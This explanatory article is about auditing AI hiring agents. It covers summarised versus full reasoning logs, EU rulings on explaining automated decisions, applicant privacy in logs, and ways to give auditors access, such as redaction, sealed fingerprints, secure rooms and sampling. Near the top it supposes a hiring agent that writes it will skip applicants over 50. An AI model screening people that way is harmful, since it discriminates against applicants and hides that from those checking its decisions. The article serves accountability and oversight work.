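When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Competitors can train their own models on another model's output, and detailed reasoning is especially useful for that. In May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. That month, Anthropic also began to summarise longer reasoning from its Claude 4 models, but made the full text available to some developers by arrangement.

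A summary is a poor substitute for the full record in an audit. Another model usually writes the summary and may leave out the one sentence that matters. If the hiring agent wrote that it would skip applicants over 50, the summarizing model might write only that the agent had narrowed the field.

AI companies have let outside evaluators see model reasoning that they don't show customers. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in August 2025, though its communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. Apollo Research read raw chains of thought from OpenAI's o3 for a joint study published the following month. But these evaluators were testing the models' general behavior, under terms agreed with the company, and neither arrangement gives applicant 31's regulator a way to get the text from one morning in March.

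An employer can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where it can save every word the model writes. It then has to pay for the computers and the staff to run them.

### What applicants and regulators may see

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with trade secrets in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit too poor. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

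The court ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the firm believes the information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

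For applicant 31, the employer could explain that four more years of managing a team would probably have earned a place on the shortlist. To know this, it would have to rerun the agent using the saved inputs. The ruling doesn't require a list of the alternatives considered, but an employer without any record of the run would struggle to explain what it had actually applied.

Employers now have a weaker defence if they argue that this right covers only automated decisions and that a recruiter approved the list. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, the court decided in an earlier case, Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A recruiter who has approved 40 lists in a row without changing a name probably draws strongly on the agent.

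Regulators can see much more than applicants. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and under the AI Act market surveillance authorities can, in certain cases, obtain data sets and source code. Staff at both must keep business secrets, and data protection staff must do so even after leaving the job, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing a regulator in the EU. A hired auditor has none of these powers and can see only what the contract allows.

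### The privacy of people in the logs

A full record of one vacancy contains personal data about 200 applicants, their referees and the recruiter. Applications can reveal illnesses, religion or trade union membership, and the agent may repeat or infer such details in its comparisons. The log also shows how long the recruiter spent on each file, which an employer could use to monitor staff.

The GDPR limits firms to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. Firms can still keep decision records, since they may process data to meet a legal obligation, but that obligation has to be reasonably clear. A firm can point to a law that lists the facts to record, but if the law requires only an "appropriate" level of detail, the firm has to justify each field itself and may decide that recording less is safer.

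Privacy law can also help an applicant get access. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, what the agent wrote about applicant 31 is probably applicant 31's personal data, but a sentence about applicant 31 may also describe applicant 112.

### Ways to limit access, and what they cost the auditor

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a full log may expose sensitive data or a company's methods, while a summary may leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, all linked to the same original record, as with the full record for the regulator and the shorter version for applicant 31. The applicant can't check whether the employer left out something important, so somebody with full access needs to compare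 the two versions, at least for a sample of cases.

Redaction means removing names and other details before the auditor reads the record. It protects applicants well but can remove evidence the auditor needs. An auditor who reads "Applicant A" and "Applicant B" can't tell whether the agent treated a Black-sounding name differently, and rerunning the agent on redacted applications tests a different decision. The employer could keep the original under seal and give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that a court could later confirm that nobody had altered it. For a short field such as a name, the software would have to add random characters before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of common names and look for a match.

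A secure viewing room protects trade secrets without removing anything from the records. In American patent cases, the other side's experts often read source code this way, on a computer without an internet connection, and may print only a limited number of pages. An auditor of the hiring pipeline could read the agent's full instructions and reasoning under the same arrangement. But if the auditor can't run searches, use a model to read the logs or rerun the agent in the room, the reading will still take 600 hours. The company may also be able to see which files the auditor opens and guess what the investigation is about.

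The cheapest option is to store detail only for flagged cases, such as those where the scores were close or the recruiter changed the list. This reduces storage and privacy risk, but the employer has to decide in advance what looks suspicious. Applicant 77's removal by the licence filter would have looked routine, so it would not have been flagged. Keeping a random sample as well would reveal some faults that the flags miss. If the employer keeps the full text of 5% of runs, though, it needs 5,980 runs to give an auditor the 299 that the sampling formula requires, and the sample has only a 5% chance of including the run behind any particular complaint.

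Since the text from one vacancy takes up less than a megabyte, the employer can keep all of it until the deadline for complaints. It can then delete what nobody has asked for, apart from a random sample for later audits. Before the deadline, it could encrypt the text and require two people to approve each access, one of them from outside the hiring department. The auditor would mainly lose the ability to investigate old decisions that nobody complained about at the time.
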